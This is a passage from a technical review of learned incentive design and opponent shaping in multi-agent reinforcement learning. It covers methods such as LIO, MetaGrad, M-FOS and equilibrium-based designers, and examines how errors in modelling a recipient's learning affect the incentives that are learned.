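On the 7×7 Cleanup map with two agents, MetaGrad performed nearly as well as a single policy trained to control both. One agent received incentives to clean while the other collected apples. With the ordinary designer, both agents cleaned occasionally and then competed for any apples that appeared. Gemp and colleagues later got good results on this map from ordinary actor-critic agents without incentives. The agents in the MetaGrad experiments learned from one step of experience at a time, as in the LIO experiments, so here too, better learners might not have needed a designer.

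### A simulated economy

The third test was Gather-Trade-Build, a simulation in which agents collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn coins. Some agents are more skilled than others. The designer sets income tax rates for seven brackets and divides the revenue equally among all agents. It tries to maximize social welfare, which Yang, Wang and colleagues define as total income multiplied by a measure of equality.

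Over four runs, MetaGrad achieved higher welfare than both the ordinary designer and the fixed US federal tax rates. Incomes were less equal than under the federal rates, but the agents produced and traded more, and even the less skilled ones had higher incomes.

Earlier work on this simulation stabilised the ordinary designer with a curriculum in which agents first learned without taxes, which the designer then introduced gradually. When Yang, Wang and colleagues started every method with agents already trained without taxes, MetaGrad still did better than the ordinary designer. It also beat the federal rates in three of four runs. In the fourth, welfare dropped abruptly around episode 150,000, which is substantial evidence about stability given so few runs. Contrary to the earlier work, the ordinary designer never overtook the federal rates in the long run.

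One MetaGrad run illustrates the risk of a short look-ahead. By episode 1,300, the designer had taxed skilled agents so heavily that incomes were almost equal, and welfare had reached an early peak. The agents had not yet responded by working less. They soon did, and their activity was lowest around episode 8,900. The designer later found tax rates that restored production. Yang, Wang and colleagues attribute the early peak to the delay between a tax and its effect on work. A designer that looks only one update ahead accounts for little of that effect. Looking further ahead, with a larger M, might have avoided the slump, but they did not test this.

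The ordinary designer did much better here than in Escape Room or Cleanup. Yang, Wang and colleagues argue that this is because agents in the economy earn something at any tax rate, so the designer always gets a score that reflects their behavior, even if it arrives an episode late. In Escape Room, incentives below about 1 give the agents no reason to pull the lever, so nobody gets out and the ordinary designer can't tell when an incentive was nearly large enough. MetaGrad can still calculate how a slightly larger payment would have changed the agents' policies, just as the giver in the lever example could tell that raising a payment of zero would help. The authors did not test this explanation, for instance by lowering the cost of pulling the lever to see whether the ordinary designer caught up.

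### Differentiating through an equilibrium

A designer could skip to the end of the learning process instead of looking further along it. In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) replace the agents' learning step with a prediction of the equilibrium they will play.

Nash equilibria are unsuitable for this because they are hard to compute and a game can have several. Some may also appear or vanish as the designer changes the payoffs, and an equilibrium that vanishes has no derivative. Thoma and colleagues instead use correlated equilibria, in which a coordinator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately recommends an action to each player. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring its recommendation. They also use a looser version, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which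 players must decide whether to deviate before they hear the recommendation.

Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is another one, so the set has no gaps. Thoma and colleagues select the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly over the possible outcomes, and there is only one of these. They also tolerate a gain of up to 0.01 from deviating, and show that the selected equilibrium σ is then differentiable almost everywhere. If G stands for the payoffs and L for the designer's loss, the gradient is

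dL/dη = ∂L/∂η + (∂L/∂σ)(dσ/dG)(dG/dη)

The factor dσ/dG does the work that the derivative of the policy update does in LIO.

Calculating it exactly is slow, so they first train a neural network to predict the equilibria of games with two to 16 actions per player. They then freeze this network and differentiate through it to train a second one, which designs the incentives. The second network learns to handle a whole class of games, whereas LIO and MetaGrad learn in one environment at a time.

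The method was tested on three tasks. In the first, an employer pays workers according to results because it cannot see what each one did. In the second, taxes influence which machines users choose for their jobs. In the third, the network has to design a game whose equilibrium matches a given pattern of behaviour. The predicted equilibria were then replaced with ones from an exact solver.

| Task | Type of equilibrium | Result with predicted equilibrium | Result with exact solver |
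|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's gain (higher is better) | Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| | Coarse | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Change in the busiest machine's finishing time (lower is better) | Correlated | −0.339 | −0.096 |
| | Coarse | −0.211 | −0.050 |
| Distance from the target behaviour (0.400 for uniformly random play) | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 |
| | Coarse | 0.043 | 0.071 |

The designs helped on average in every case, but much of the apparent benefit disappeared when they were evaluated with the exact solver. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the design network learned to exploit errors in the prediction network, and suggest continuing to train the prediction network on the games that the design network produces. Real learners would add another source of error, because even learning rules that provably lead players to the set of correlated equilibria may not reach the particular one that the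 designer assumed.

### Requiring a best response

Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, return to the textbook bilevel problem, in which each follower finds its best policy. The leader chooses the payments η and the followers' policies θ together, subject to a constraint:

Σᵢ Vᵢ(θᵢ; η) ≥ Σᵢ Vᵢ*(η)

The left side is what the followers earn with policies θ, and the right side is the most they could earn with those payments. The left side can never be larger, so the constraint holds only if every follower is playing a best response. To adjust the payments, the algorithm compares how often a follower takes each paid action under θ with how often it would under its best response. This doesn't require differentiating through learning updates or computing second derivatives.

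Wei and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where no small change within the constraint improves the leader's objective. With a fixed step size, their bound shrinks only to a level that depends on the step size. A stationary point may be a poor solution. In one of their examples, the leader earns 5 if one of two followers does what the leader wants and 6 if both do. The first follower requires a payment of 1 and the second requires 2, and the leader's cost is the sum of the payments it offers.

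| Payments | Leader's result |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 4 |
| 0 and 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 |

All four are stationary points. Paying only the first follower is best, but an algorithm that starts with no payments could keep offering none, because offering 0.1 costs 0.1 and changes nobody's behaviour.

In a grid game with two simulated robots, the leader's final result was 0.07, 8.94 or 1.75, depending on where the algorithm started. The best result came when the algorithm started from robot policies that already suited the leader.

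LIO's single learning step has an advantage here, because a recipient that is still learning responds a little even to a payment that is too small, while one that always plays its exact best response doesn't respond until the payment is large enough. Wei and colleagues also tried policies that respond more smoothly to payments, but these had several stationary points too.

Their proof assumes that followers cannot affect each other's rewards or surroundings, so it does not cover social dilemmas. It also assumes that the leader knows how each follower's environment works and that a follower with several equally good policies picks the one the leader prefers.

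### Recovering an unknown incentive rule

An observer can also differentiate through agents' learning to find out what incentives somebody else has set for them. In *DIML*, An and Du (2026) consider an observer that sees what a group of agents do over time but not the rewards they receive. For example, an auditor of an online platform might see sellers change their prices without knowing how the platform rewards them.

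The method starts with a guess at the incentive rule, represented by a neural network. For every agent and every round, it calculates what the agent would have earned from each possible action, given what the others did. It feeds these payoffs into a model of how the agents learn, which keeps a running average of each action's payoffs and gives actions with higher averages a higher probability. The method then differentiates through the whole sequence of learning steps and adjusts the rule to make the observed actions more probable. LIO uses the derivative to change what a recipient will learn, while this method uses it to find the incentives that best explain what the agents have already learned.

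An and Du prove what an observer can recover in a simplified version of the model, where agents respond directly to current payoffs. If u(a) is the payoff for action a, and k measures how strongly payoffs influence choices, the probabilities of two actions satisfy

p(a) / p(a′) = exp(k[u(a) − u(a′)])

With k = 1, an agent that picks the first of two actions 73% of the time must earn about 1 more from it than from the second. Adding 5 to both payoffs would leave its choices unchanged, so we can infer only the difference between payoffs from its behaviour. If k is also unknown, we can infer these differences only up to a common scale. In this simplified model, the estimate provably converges to the true rule as the data grow, once a convention has fixed the constant that we cannot infer from behaviour.

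In simulations with four agents and a randomly generated incentive rule, the full method recovered payoff differences more accurately than a method that estimated a separate payoff for every combination of actions. It also worked with congestion charges and subsidies for public goods, though a method given the form of the rule in advance did better. In games with up to 300 agents, its errors in payoff differences remained very small.

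These results depend on modeling the agents' learning correctly. When An and Du gave the method incorrect learning settings, such as the wrong k, its estimates in the four-agent test got worse as training went on. In every test where they tried this, the recovered rule poorly predicted how the agents would behave if they learned differently.

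## What must the incentivizer know about the recipient, and can it estimate it?

MetaGrad and the basic form of LIO both read the recipients' policy parameters directly. A programmer who trains every agent in one simulation can arrange that, but an agent that meets strangers cannot. LIO's gradient for one recipient shows what else the incentivizer has to know:

∇_η J = β Σₜ [v · ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ; θ)] ∇_η Gₜ

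Gₜ is the recipient's return, including the incentives, and v measures how the incentivizer's return in the validation trajectory would change with the recipient's updated parameters.

| What the incentivizer needs | Where it enters |
|---|---|
| The recipient's policy parameters | ∇ log π, both in the bracket and in v |
| Its observations and actions | The inputs to ∇ log π |
| Its learning rate | β, which multiplies the benefit but not the cost |
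| Its optimiser | The formula for the policy update, here one plain gradient step |
| Its rewards and discount factor | G; the extrinsic rewards drop out of ∇_η G but still affect the updated policy |
| The timing of its updates | One update between the learning episode and the validation trajectory |
| A reward channel that it trains on | ∇_η G, which is zero if the recipient ignores the payments |

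Yang and colleagues met all these conditions by construction. They updated every policy with plain gradient steps, and every recipient they paired with LIO learned by policy gradient or actor-critic. They also assumed a recipient cannot refuse a reward.

### Errors in the learning rate and the policy

The lever example gives a sense of how much each error matters. The recipient pulls the lever half the time and has a learning rate of 0.1. Raising the payment by 1 adds 0.0625 to the incentivizer's next return and costs the incentivizer 0.5c.

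An incentivizer that assumed a learning rate of 0.2 would estimate the gain at 0.125. If payments are free, the error only makes its steps in the right direction larger, and an optimiser that rescales gradients, such as Adam, would cancel the increase. But if c is 0.2, the extra payment costs 0.1. This is more than the true gain but less than the estimated gain, so the incentivizer raises a payment that it should cut. A wrong learning rate has the same effect as a wrong cost weight. With several recipients, uneven errors also matter, because one network sets all the payments and an overestimated term for one recipient can outweigh the others.

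A wrong estimate of the policy does more damage. Suppose the recipient has already learned to pull the lever 95% of the time, but the incentivizer's recipient model still assumes 50%. With a sigmoid policy, an extra unit of reward moves θ in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the real recipient and 0.25 for the model, so the model overstates the recipient's sensitivity about fivefold. The effect of θ on the probability of pulling is also proportional to p(1 − p), so the predicted gain is about 28 times too large (0.0625 instead of 0.0023). The incentivizer would keep raising the reward it offers even though the recipient already pulls the lever almost every time.

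That calculation takes both factors from the model. If the incentivizer instead combines a wrong model with real episodes, it can even get the direction wrong. A constant added to the return normally has no effect on a policy gradient, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own actions. The average is no longer zero if the actions come from a recipient that pulls 95% of the time but the derivatives come from a model in which it pulls 50% of the time. Suppose the incentivizer also loses 20 in every episode, whatever the recipient does. This loss should not change v, but v comes out at −4.25 instead of 0.475, which wrongly implies that more pulling would hurt the incentivizer.

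Subtracting the average return first removes this error, and in this one-parameter example it restores v exactly. Yang and colleagues' loss for LIO uses the raw return. MetaGrad's designer subtracts a critic's estimate of the return, which should make it less vulnerable to this error if it had to use estimated policies.

### What the recipient sees and what it wants

An incentivizer can also misjudge a policy because it doesn't see what the recipient sees. Suppose a light that only the recipient can see is on half the time, and the recipient pulls the lever 99% of the time when the light is on and 1% of the time when it is off. The incentivizer sees the recipient pull half the time, so the recipient appears undecided and p(1 − p) appears to be 0.25. The true value is 0.0099 whether the light is on or off, so the incentivizer overestimates the recipient's sensitivity about 25-fold.

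Random exploration causes a milder version of the same problem. A recipient whose learned policy pulls the lever 99% of the time might pick one of three moves at random on a tenth of its steps. It would then pull the lever about 92% of the time, and a model that ignores the exploration would overestimate the sensitivity of its learned policy by a factor of seven.

The recipient's extrinsic rewards matter much less. If the incentivizer wrongly assumed that pulling the lever carried no penalty for the recipient, it would predict an updated θ of 0 instead of −0.025, and its gradient would change by less than a thousandth. Payments add to the recipient's other rewards, so the incentivizer can compute how its own payment enters the recipient's return. A LOLA agent needs to know how its own moves affect the other player's return before it can predict that player's response.

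The recipient's rewards matter again when the incentivizer looks further ahead. After 100 updates without incentives, the real recipient would pull the lever about 13% of the time, while a model that left out the penalty for pulling would still predict 50%. Rewards also matter if the recipient rescales them before training, as many reinforcement learning programs do, because the effect of an incentive then depends on the size of the recipient's other rewards.

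### The optimiser and the timing

Adam's steps stay roughly the same length whether the gradient is large or small. In the extreme case, a recipient moves θ by exactly 0.1 each time, down if pulling the lever loses reward on average and up if it gains. Raising the incentive from 0 to 0.9 then doesn't change the recipient's update. An incentivizer that modeled this update correctly would compute a gradient of zero and never start offering incentives.

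An incentivizer that wrongly assumed the recipient takes plain gradient steps would keep raising its payment. With an incentive learning rate b of 1, the payment would stall a little above 0.8, because the recipient would abandon the lever faster than the payment grew. With b = 2, the payment would pass 1 after about ten rounds, and the recipient would start returning to the lever. A less accurate model can therefore occasionally lead to a better result, because it predicts a nonzero slope where the recipient's real response is flat.

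An error about when the recipient updates mostly acts like an error in its learning rate. If the recipient averages ten episodes before each update, an incentivizer that assumes a full update after every episode will overestimate the effect of each episode's incentives tenfold. An incentivizer that reads the recipient's real parameters has no update to differentiate in nine out of ten episodes, so only the cost term changes its incentives in those episodes.

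An incentive above 1 makes pulling the lever worthwhile for any recipient that learns from reward, however it learns, so none of these errors changes which incentives work. The model of the recipient affects whether the incentivizer finds such an incentive, how long that takes and how much more than necessary it gives.

### Recipients that learn values

A Q-learner has no policy parameters to differentiate, only an estimated value for each action. After it pulls the lever, it moves its estimate Q for pulling toward what it just earned:

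Q̂ = Q + β(η − 1 − Q)

If the recipient always picks the action with the highest estimated value, a slightly larger incentive usually doesn't change its next action. The action switches only when the incentive crosses a threshold. The derivative of the action with respect to the incentive is therefore zero almost everywhere, so LIO has no useful gradient to follow.

A softer rule, in which the probability of an action rises smoothly with its estimated value, does give a derivative, but not the one in LIO's formula. If the log-odds of pulling equal the difference between the two estimates, one more unit of payment raises the log-odds by βp on average, compared with βp(1 − p) for the policy gradient learner. The Q-learner therefore responds twice as strongly at p = 0.5 and 20 times as strongly at p = 0.95.

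The two learners also end up pulling the lever at different rates. With a payment of 2, the Q-learner's estimated value of pulling settles at 1, and it pulls about 73% of the time, while the policy gradient learner keeps moving towards 100%. An incentivizer that models a Q-learner as a policy gradient learner could wait indefinitely for it to approach 100%.

*LOQA* (2024) builds opponent shaping on this kind of learner. It assumes that the other agent samples actions with probabilities that depend on their values, and it estimates those values from sampled play. Its basic form also uses the other agent's actual value function, but an agent without access to that function would use its own estimate instead. The same approach might suit incentives well, since rewarding an action directly raises its value. Yang and colleagues never paired LIO with a value learner. The only Q-learner in their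 experiments was the recipient they paired with a rival method.

Some evidence suggests that opponent shaping can work even when the shaper assumes the wrong learning rule. Foerster and colleagues entered LOLA in a round-robin tournament with other learning algorithms, including two kinds of Q-learner that do not take the gradient step LOLA assumes. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA earned the highest average return in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but ranked only near the middle in matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

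A more accurate model of the opponent did not help LOLA either. Two LOLA agents, each wrongly treating the other as a naive learner, averaged −1.04 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When one of them correctly modelled the other as a LOLA learner, it averaged −1.17. These results come from small games with exact gradients. LOLA also often learns a strategy similar to tit-for-tat, which rewards cooperation from any opponent that can learn.

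### LIO with an estimated recipient

Yang and colleagues call the version of LIO that doesn't read other agents' parameters LIO-dec. After each episode, it fits a recipient model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recipient's recorded actions most probable:

θ_est = argmax_θ Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ; θ)

Baumann and colleagues had proposed the same estimate for their planning agent and said it was restrictive to assume direct access to the players' parameters and gradients. They noted that agents might have reason to hide their inner workings.

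LIO-dec then applies a fictitious update to the model, using the rewards that the recipient received:

θ̂_est = θ_est + β Σₜ Gₜ(η) ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ; θ_est)

The incentivizer differentiates through the predicted update as it would through the actual one. Meanwhile, the real recipient makes its own update, and the incentivizer bases its next fit on the recipient's resulting behavior. An error in one predicted update therefore doesn't carry over to the next, whereas it would if the incentivizer simulated many updates without checking them against the recipient's behavior.

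A single episode gives too little data to estimate the recipient's policy reliably. A recipient that picks the same action 95% of the time will pick it on all five steps in 77% of Escape Room episodes. In the lever example, a maximum likelihood fit to one such episode would put the probability p at 100%, which makes p(1 − p) zero and the recipient seem impossible to influence. An unlucky episode with two exceptions would put p at 60% and make the recipient seem very easy to influence. Foerster and colleagues, who used the same kind of estimate in LOLA, fitted their model incrementally to recent data. This smooths out the noise, but the estimate lags behind a recipient that is still learning.

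LIO-dec still solved the two- and three-agent Escape Room, but more slowly than ordinary LIO. Yang and colleagues report no results for it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Cleanup or the five-agent Escape Room, although they tested ordinary LIO in all three.

Estimating another agent is also unusually easy in Escape Room. There are three possible moves, and all agents see each other's positions and disclose their moves. Each agent's extrinsic reward follows from this public information. The incentives are less public, so in the three-agent game, agent 1 would need to know the rewards that passed between agents 2 and 3 to reconstruct what agent 2 saw and earned.

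LIO-dec does not need the recipient's parameters, but it still uses the recipient's observations and individual rewards, and assumes that the recipient learns by reinforcement learning. The fictitious update also needs a learning rate and a schedule. Yang and colleagues argue that information about observations, actions and rewards is available wherever incentives are feasible, because giving incentives rationally requires it.

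That is more than their own algorithm requires. The incentive function takes only the incentivizer's observation and the other agents' actions, so it can reward an agent for cleaning without knowing what that agent saw or what other rewards it received. Only the training procedure uses the recipient's observations and rewards, and the lever example suggests that training could work without accurate rewards if it looks only one small update ahead. The recipient's observations are harder to replace. An incentivizer could reconstruct them by re-centring its own view in the small Cleanup maps, where every agent sees everything, but not where agents see only their surroundings.

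### What "decentralized" means

Yang and colleagues present LIO as compatible with fully decentralized learning. The submitted paper defined "decentralized" in a footnote, and a NeurIPS reviewer asked for a more explicit definition. The reviewer pointed out that the term can also mean that agents have no access to the global state or to other agents' actions, during training or afterwards, but LIO agents seem to have access to both.

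The reply was that the word referred only to the agents' objectives. A social dilemma is difficult because no agent can optimise the group's total reward directly, and this holds however much the agents can see. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, self-interested learners defect even though nothing about the game is hidden.

Gemp and colleagues objected that LIO is hard to scale and decentralize because each agent needs access to every other agent's policy, rule for giving rewards and return. They overstate the need for the reward-giving rule. To predict a recipient's update exactly, an incentivizer has to know how much reward the recipient received from others, but the rule that produced those amounts does not appear in the gradient. Their objection about policies is correct for basic LIO, and LIO-dec only partly answers it, since each agent still has to fit and differentiate a model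 of every other agent.

Gemp and colleagues' own method, D3C, faced a similar obstacle because exact gradients would require each agent to differentiate through all the other agents' losses. The reinforcement learning version replaces those gradients with noisy estimates from trial changes. Its agents then share only their rewards, which are one number per agent per step, whereas a policy may have thousands of parameters.

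The reply to the reviewer is reasonable as a definition, but it doesn't settle whether an independent agent could use LIO. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) take the strictest view in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, arguing that access to other agents' parameters during training is justifiable only when all the agents share a goal, because agents with separate goals have private strategies. By that standard, the basic form of LIO suits a simulation that one owner controls, and LIO-dec comes closer to something an independent agent could run.

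The incentivizer needs this access for as long as it keeps learning. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes LIO among the methods that need information about other agents at every update, and contrasts it with the paper's own learned update rule, which needs such information only during an earlier training phase. If an LIO agent stopped learning, its incentive function could keep giving rewards without a model of the recipients, but it would no longer adapt to them.

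### What estimation costs

Foerster and colleagues made the clearest comparison between real and estimated parameters, using LOLA in the Coin Game, where agents cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. Naive learners pick up coins indiscriminately, so about half of what they collect is their own colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters raised that share to about 80%. Agents that estimated the parameters reached about 60%, roughly a third of the improvement, and their training was less stable. They did worse even though they played thousands of parallel episodes between updates, far more data than the single episode a LIO-dec agent gets.

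Foerster and colleagues attribute the loss to noise in the estimated parameters, which adds variance and bias to the gradient. They point out that nobody can recover a neural network's exact parameters from its behaviour, because different parameters can produce the same behaviour. For example, reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged.

Reordering is harmless here because the reordered network would learn in the same way, but other differences matter. Suppose the log-odds of pulling a lever are the product of two parameters, w₁w₂. A recipient with parameters 1 and 1 behaves exactly like one with 2 and 0.5. But a small gradient step changes the log-odds in proportion to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first recipient and 4.25 for the second, so the same payment has more than twice the effect on the second. No amount of data about their current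 behaviour would distinguish them. The incentivizer would have to watch how the recipient changes after it receives payments.

A poor estimate of the other agent's policy may hurt LIO less than LOLA. LOLA uses the estimate to work out how an agent's own moves affect the other agent's learning, while an LIO agent can compute exactly how the rewards it gives depend on its incentive function. Nobody has compared how much a poor estimate hurts each method in the same game.

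Yang, Wang and colleagues write that behavioural cloning, in which a model learns to imitate an agent's recorded actions, could remove MetaGrad's need for the agents' parameters and gradients. They cite LOLA and LIO as methods that have demonstrated behavioural cloning, but report no test of it with MetaGrad. These precedents offer limited support, since LOLA lost most of its advantage when it used cloning and LIO-dec has only been tried in Escape Room.

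Cloning would be easier for MetaGrad in Cleanup and the simulated economy because all the agents shared one set of policy parameters, and the designer could therefore fit a single model to all their actions. The economy would be harder in other respects. The agents there learn with PPO, so the designer would have to reproduce the PPO update as well as the policy. It would also need more information about the agents' preferences, because the effect of a tax on an agent's reward depends on how much the agent values income, whereas an incentive in Escape Room is simply added to the reward. Yang, Wang and colleagues' designer did not observe the agents' skills or utility functions when it set taxes, but it was trained using updates that the agents had computed from those utilities. A designer with only cloned policies would have to estimate the utilities too.

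### Modelling decisions instead of learning

Lin and colleagues report a case in which estimated models worked as well as the real ones. Their agents play a donation game. In each round, one agent chooses how much to give another, from 0 to 1, and the recipient of the donation gains more than the donor loses. The recipient then rates the donor, also from 0 to 1, and the rating becomes part of the donor's public reputation. Later partners see that reputation and decide how much to give.

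A generous act can pay off only by affecting the rating, which affects the reputation, which affects what other agents give. The Reciprocity Gradient differentiates through this whole chain. Because the learner doesn't know how the others decide, it fits two neural networks to its past interactions with each of them, one for how much they give and one for how they rate. It then freezes these networks, updates its policy several times against them, and collects more data from the real game.

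In the main experiment, the learner faced one agent that always refuses to give and one that gives more when both its own reputation and its partner's are high. To do well, the learner had to adapt both its donations and its ratings to the agent it was dealing with. It reached 99% of the payoff under full cooperation, the same as a version that could differentiate through the others' actual rules. Standard reinforcement learning methods settled on giving or rating the same way regardless of the situation. In a related experiment, the learner chose only its donations, and the others followed a strict rating rule. Using a single network to model all the other agents, the learner earned 93–95% of the reference payoff in groups of five to 30.

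The results probably differ from LOLA's in the Coin Game because the learner had to estimate something different. The other agents in the donation game don't learn, so data from early episodes remain valid, and their fixed rules are smooth functions of a few numbers. The learner needs to know how a partner's next decision depends on a reputation that the partner can already see. An incentivizer instead needs to know how a reward will change the recipient's policy. It can observe that change only after the recipient has learned, and by then the recipient may respond differently to the next reward.

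Lin and colleagues' result therefore shows that differentiating through estimated models can work very well when the models are accurate, but it is little evidence of whether an agent can estimate another agent's learning. Even with fixed rules, the method did worse over long chains. When no pair of agents met more than once in the same role, so a learner could benefit only through third parties, the learner's payoff fell to 79% of the reference and it began to give every agent the same rating.

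### Learning how the recipient learns

An incentivizer could estimate the recipient's learning rule itself. *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (2020) does this with LOLAM, a version of LOLA, in games where each player has several goals and doesn't know how the other weighs its own. Without that knowledge, a LOLA agent couldn't predict how the other player's policy would change, even if it knew that player's learning algorithm.

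LOLAM instead records how the other player's estimated policy has changed and fits a Gaussian process to that record. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts an unknown function from examples, giving more weight to similar ones. LOLAM uses the predicted learning step directly, without calculating the other player's objective or its gradient, so it makes no assumption about the learning algorithm. This could help if the other player uses an unexpected one.

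The incentivizer could similarly record which rewards the recipient received and how its behaviour changed afterwards. From this record, it could estimate the recipient's learning rate and the effect of its optimiser, and distinguish parameters such as (1, 1) from (2, 0.5). But it would have to vary the rewards enough to learn from the results, and some of them would be wasted. It would also need many examples, because even the small Escape Room networks have a few thousand parameters, compared with only a few for the policies in simple table games.

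Work on "steering", in which a mediator uses rewards to guide learning agents towards a chosen outcome, treats this kind of uncertainty more formally. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) develops methods for different degrees of uncertainty about the agents. It covers agents whose next policy depends only on their current policy and rewards, and leaves agents with a longer memory to future work. That limit matters in practice because Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, so two agents that train with it can take different steps even if they have the same policy and rewards.

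*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) assumes much less about how each agent learns. It requires only that the agents have no regret, meaning that over time they earn on average about as much as the best fixed strategy would have earned. Many learning algorithms meet this condition. The game has so many similar agents that no single one affects the outcome. The mediator doesn't know how actions lead from one state to another, so it pays the agents to explore and estimates this from what they do. The total payments and the total shortfall from the target both provably grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so their averages per round shrink towards zero. This guarantee applies when the agents receive no rewards except the mediator's, so the mediator doesn't have to outweigh what they already want.

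No published experiments appear to train LIO or MetaGrad with a deliberately wrong recipient model. The nearest test is An and Du's work on recovering hidden incentives, in which wrong learning settings made the estimates worse as training went on. Their observer could only watch, whereas an incentivizer that keeps playing sees how the recipient responds to its incentives and can refit its estimate of the recipient's policy after every episode. Refitting alone would not correct a wrong assumption about how the recipient learns.

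## Can incentives be learned with no model of how the recipient learns?

An incentivizer can avoid wrong assumptions about how a recipient learns by not modelling that learning at all. It can keep its incentive function fixed while the recipient learns for a while, then check whether its own return has risen. It doesn't need to know the recipient's parameters, learning rate or optimiser.

The lever example shows why the incentivizer has to wait for the recipient to make many updates. Suppose the incentivizer compares paying 2 per pull with paying nothing, and can reset the recipient to a pulling probability of one half before each trial. After one average update, the recipient pulls 50.6% of the time with the payment and 49.4% without it. The incentivizer's expected returns, before subtracting payments, differ by only 0.125. Since a single episode brings it either 10 or 0, it would need about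 12,800 trials of each option for that difference to be twice its standard error. After 100 updates, the probabilities are about 87% and 13%, and a few test episodes would be enough.

In the same example, LIO's gradient estimate is 0.26 in about one round out of four and zero otherwise, so its average is two standard errors above zero after about 12 rounds. An incentivizer without the derivative therefore needs far more play, and it has to let the recipient learn for a long time before judging the result.

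### A slower timescale

The simplest of these methods is the two-timescale agent that Yang and colleagues built for the asymmetric Escape Room. It has the same give-reward action as their other comparison agents, but learns more slowly than the recipient. It keeps its policy fixed for an "epoch" that spans many of the recipient's episodes. At the end of the epoch, it plays some test episodes and learns only from its average extrinsic reward in them.

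This agent did learn to give rewards. The pair's combined return rose, but much more gradually than with LIO, because each epoch takes many episodes and produces only one number to learn from. By contrast, agents that learned to give rewards within single episodes never found the cooperative solution in this game.

The comparison is imperfect because the agents had different partners. LIO's partner was a policy gradient learner. The two-timescale agent needed a partner that learned faster, to keep its epochs short, so it was paired with a Q-learner that stores its values in a table. Yang and colleagues also note that the two-timescale method suits only a two-player game with fixed roles. If both agents gave rewards, each would have to stay fixed while the other learned.

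### A whole training run as one episode

The two-timescale agent ignores everything that happens between the start of an epoch and the final test. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, make use of that period. Their method, M-FOS, treats a partner's whole course of learning as one long game, the meta-game, and each ordinary episode as a single move in it. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, training works like this:

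1. The M-FOS agent and its partner start with random policies.
2. They play an episode, and the partner updates its policy by its own learning rule.
3. The M-FOS agent observes the result and chooses its own policy for the next episode. A neural network called the meta-policy makes this choice.
4. After 100 episodes, the M-FOS agent adds up its returns and adjusts the meta-policy to raise the total.
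5. It starts again with a new partner.

M-FOS avoids the timing problem because the benefit of influencing the partner comes within the same meta-game. For the M-FOS agent, the partner's learning is how the meta-game moves from one state to the next, so ordinary reinforcement learning can handle it without differentiating through the partner's update.

The table shows average rewards per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns −1 and mutual defection −2.

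| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until its partner cooperates. It then alternates between defecting and rewarding cooperation just enough to keep it going. The naive learner ends up with less than it would get from mutual defection, because its gradient steps are too small to keep up with these changes. Two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate, but only when they first trained against naive learners, which were gradually replaced with other M-FOS agents.

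Lu and colleagues trained the meta-policy with both PPO and a genetic algorithm, and reported the better result for each pairing. The −0.73 against LOLA came from the genetic algorithm. The PPO version earned −1.03 while LOLA earned −1.02, so it did not exploit LOLA.

M-FOS is "model-free" in the sense that it has no model of how its partner learns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the other small games, however, it observed both players' exact policies from the previous episode. It had to rely on past play only in the Coin Game, where it earned 44.26 against a PPO learner's −24.62. In the same game, two M-FOS agents earned 20.56 each, compared with 4.25 for two PPO learners.

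### What the meta-game costs

In the small games, the PPO version of M-FOS trained on batches of 4,096 parallel meta-games. Each meta-game has 100 partner updates, so one batch contains 409,600. The partner must also start afresh after every meta-game. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) object in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* that this is unrealistic when the partner's interests partly conflict with the agent's own.

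M-FOS trains on simulated partners that a programmer can reset, so it still depends partly on a model of how the partner learns. It doesn't require anyone to write down the partner's learning rule, but its meta-policy learns what works against the partners it trained with. If a real partner learned at a different rate, the meta-policy might choose badly, much as LIO would with the wrong β.

The amount of play needed may also grow quickly with the size of the game. Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, derived a bound for a simplified M-FOS that chooses from a finite grid of policies. For the version that observes past play, the number of samples that suffices grows in proportion to

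(|S||A|)^(2nh)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions in the ordinary game, n is the number of agents and h is the length of the history that the shaper sees. Matching pennies has one state, two actions and two players, so every extra step of history multiplies the bound by 2⁴ = 16. Fung and colleagues report that experiments with histories of two, three and four steps were consistent with this. They could not run the version that observes policies even in matching pennies, because its table of values did not fit in memory.

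Zhou and colleagues cite this result as a reason to avoid the meta-game. However, it is an upper bound on the number of samples needed by one algorithm that stores its values in a table, and it does not show that every shaper needs that many. M-FOS uses neural networks, which can generalise between similar situations.

### One network with a longer memory

M-FOS uses one network to play the game and another to steer the first between episodes. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) replaces both with a single recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The resulting agent, Shaper, keeps this memory when an episode ends and clears it only at the end of the trial, after the partner has made many updates.

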